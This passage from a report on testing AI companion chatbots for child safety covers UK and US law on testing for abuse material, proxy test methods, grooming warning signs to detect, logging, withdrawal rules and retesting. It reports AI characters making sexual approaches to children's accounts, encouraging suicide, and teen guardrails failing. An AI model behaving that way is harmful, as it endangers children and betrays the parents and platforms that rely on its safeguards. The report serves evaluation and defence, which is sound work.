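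The Institute's before-and-after design is much better than no comparison, though OpenAI may have made other changes to ChatGPT that August. Testing adult accounts at both times would have helped separate those changes from the teen features. The Institute also has mixed interests, because Common Sense Media campaigns on children's use of technology and, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), receives money from OpenAI. The funding doesn't seem to have made the verdict more favorable.

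### Testing within the law

Testers can't safely check for sexual content involving minors by trying to produce it, because making or keeping sexual images of children is a crime in both Britain and the United States, and good intentions don't automatically excuse it. DIGIT, a technology news site, explains that this liability stopped UK developers from testing their models, so people could remove images only after someone had created them.

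The legal risk is clearest for images, which matters when testing companions that send pictures. Text can carry legal risk too, because obscenity law in both countries can apply to writing. A company that repeated the ParentsTogether test every month would accumulate sexual roleplay with personas presented as children, so it should get legal advice before it starts.

The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* describes powers for two ministers to designate AI developers and child-protection charities as authorised testers. The powers came from an amendment to the bill that became the Crime and Policing Act, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. Only certain provisions came into force that June, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). A company therefore has to confirm that the testing powers are in force and that ministers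 have designated it.

The Act also creates an offence covering AI models optimised to make child abuse images, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet. An August 2026 copy of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) still marked the section on image generators "prospective", meaning not yet in force. Once the section takes effect, researchers who fine-tune a model to see how easily it could produce such images might need authorisation for the model as well as its output.

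The United States seems to have no equivalent scheme, so an American company that tests for this content may have no clear protection. Even the audits that California will require wouldn't exempt anyone from federal criminal law. A company that operates in both countries also can't assume that one set of rules covers both. Gullon-Scott (*Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, 2026) argues that British law would not accept an American court's ruling on AI-generated images.

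Testers can check refusals without producing prohibited content by sending requests that a lawyer has approved and having the software stop at the decision, so that the log contains only "refused" or "allowed". This test can miss failures because a model that refuses a direct request may still drift into the same content during a long scene.

Testers can also check the two halves of a filter separately. One classifier detects characters who come across as minors, and testers can check it with innocent conversations about school and family. The other detects romantic or sexual content, and testers can check it with scenes between characters who are plainly adults. They then send the software both flags artificially to confirm that it blocks the scene. If the first classifier catches 90% of cases and the second 95%, and their errors are independent, the pair would catch about 86%. But the errors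 may well be correlated, because a classifier that recognises a child in a classroom could miss the same child in a romance.

For a persona product, the most useful substitute is probably to test for non-sexual warning signs. An adult tester with a child's account can check whether an adult character asks for secrecy, calls the relationship special, criticizes the child's parents or suggests going somewhere private. ParentsTogether's list of harms includes all of these. The tester ends the conversation at the first such sign and records a failure, because a character that asks a child to keep secrets from her parents has failed regardless of what it says next. The test therefore doesn't show whether the filter would have blocked the next message.

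### A release routine

A company could let creators publish freely by link but keep each new character out of search and recommendations until it passes an automated test with simulated users. Human testers would then check the most popular characters and archetypes that have caused problems before, such as possessive lovers and therapists.

The testers should be adults who didn't create the character, because creators know what they intended and may not notice when the character behaves differently. Clinicians should write the crisis scenarios and judge the results. An outside group should repeat part of the testing with accounts the company can't recognise, and should be free to publish what it finds.

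Every test should include a neutral character in the same scenarios, and an adult account alongside each child's account. For each conversation, the testers log:

- the versions of the model, app, company instructions and character description
- the account's registered age, country and history, and when any link to a parent became active
- every message, including those a filter blocked, so that harmful replies can be compared with the total
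- who first raised the sensitive subject
- any notifications or alerts, with the time they arrived

The fourth item would have made the ParentsTogether totals far more informative, and the second would have resolved much of OpenAI's dispute with the Youth AI Safety Institute. If a test accidentally produces possible child abuse material, the tester should stop, follow a procedure that lawyers have already approved, and not copy the material into the ordinary log.

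The company should withdraw a character the same day if there is even one confirmed case of it making a sexual or romantic approach to a child's account or encouraging suicide. The company should then run the same scenario with the neutral character. If that character also fails, the fault is probably in the model or the app, and removing one character won't fix the others. In that case, the company should suspend the feature for the affected users until the fault is fixed. For less serious behaviour, such as jealousy in an adult romance, it can compare how often the character and the neutral one show the behaviour, and send the character's description back to its creator. It should also look for copies of a withdrawn character and tell users why it was removed, since they may be attached to it.

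A pass applies only to the product as it was on the day of the test.

| What changed | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The model | Everything, on a sample of characters |
| A character's description | That character, including the usual unsafe traits of its archetype |
| Memory | Long conversations, and ones that resume after several days |
| A voice or avatar | The character's portrayed age, and whether the voice stays the same in long sessions |
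| A filter or the company's instructions | Refusals, reworded messages, and harmless scenes that the filter might block |
| Recommendations | Which characters a new child's account sees first |
| Age checks, alerts or notifications | New and old accounts, in every country and on every access point |

The first row is hardest to follow for a company that rents its model, because the developer may update the model without much notice. The company can ask for a fixed version and run the same few dozen conversations every day to catch unannounced changes. Whoever ends up owning Character.AI should start with that row if they move its characters to a different model, since the old test results would no longer apply to any of the characters.
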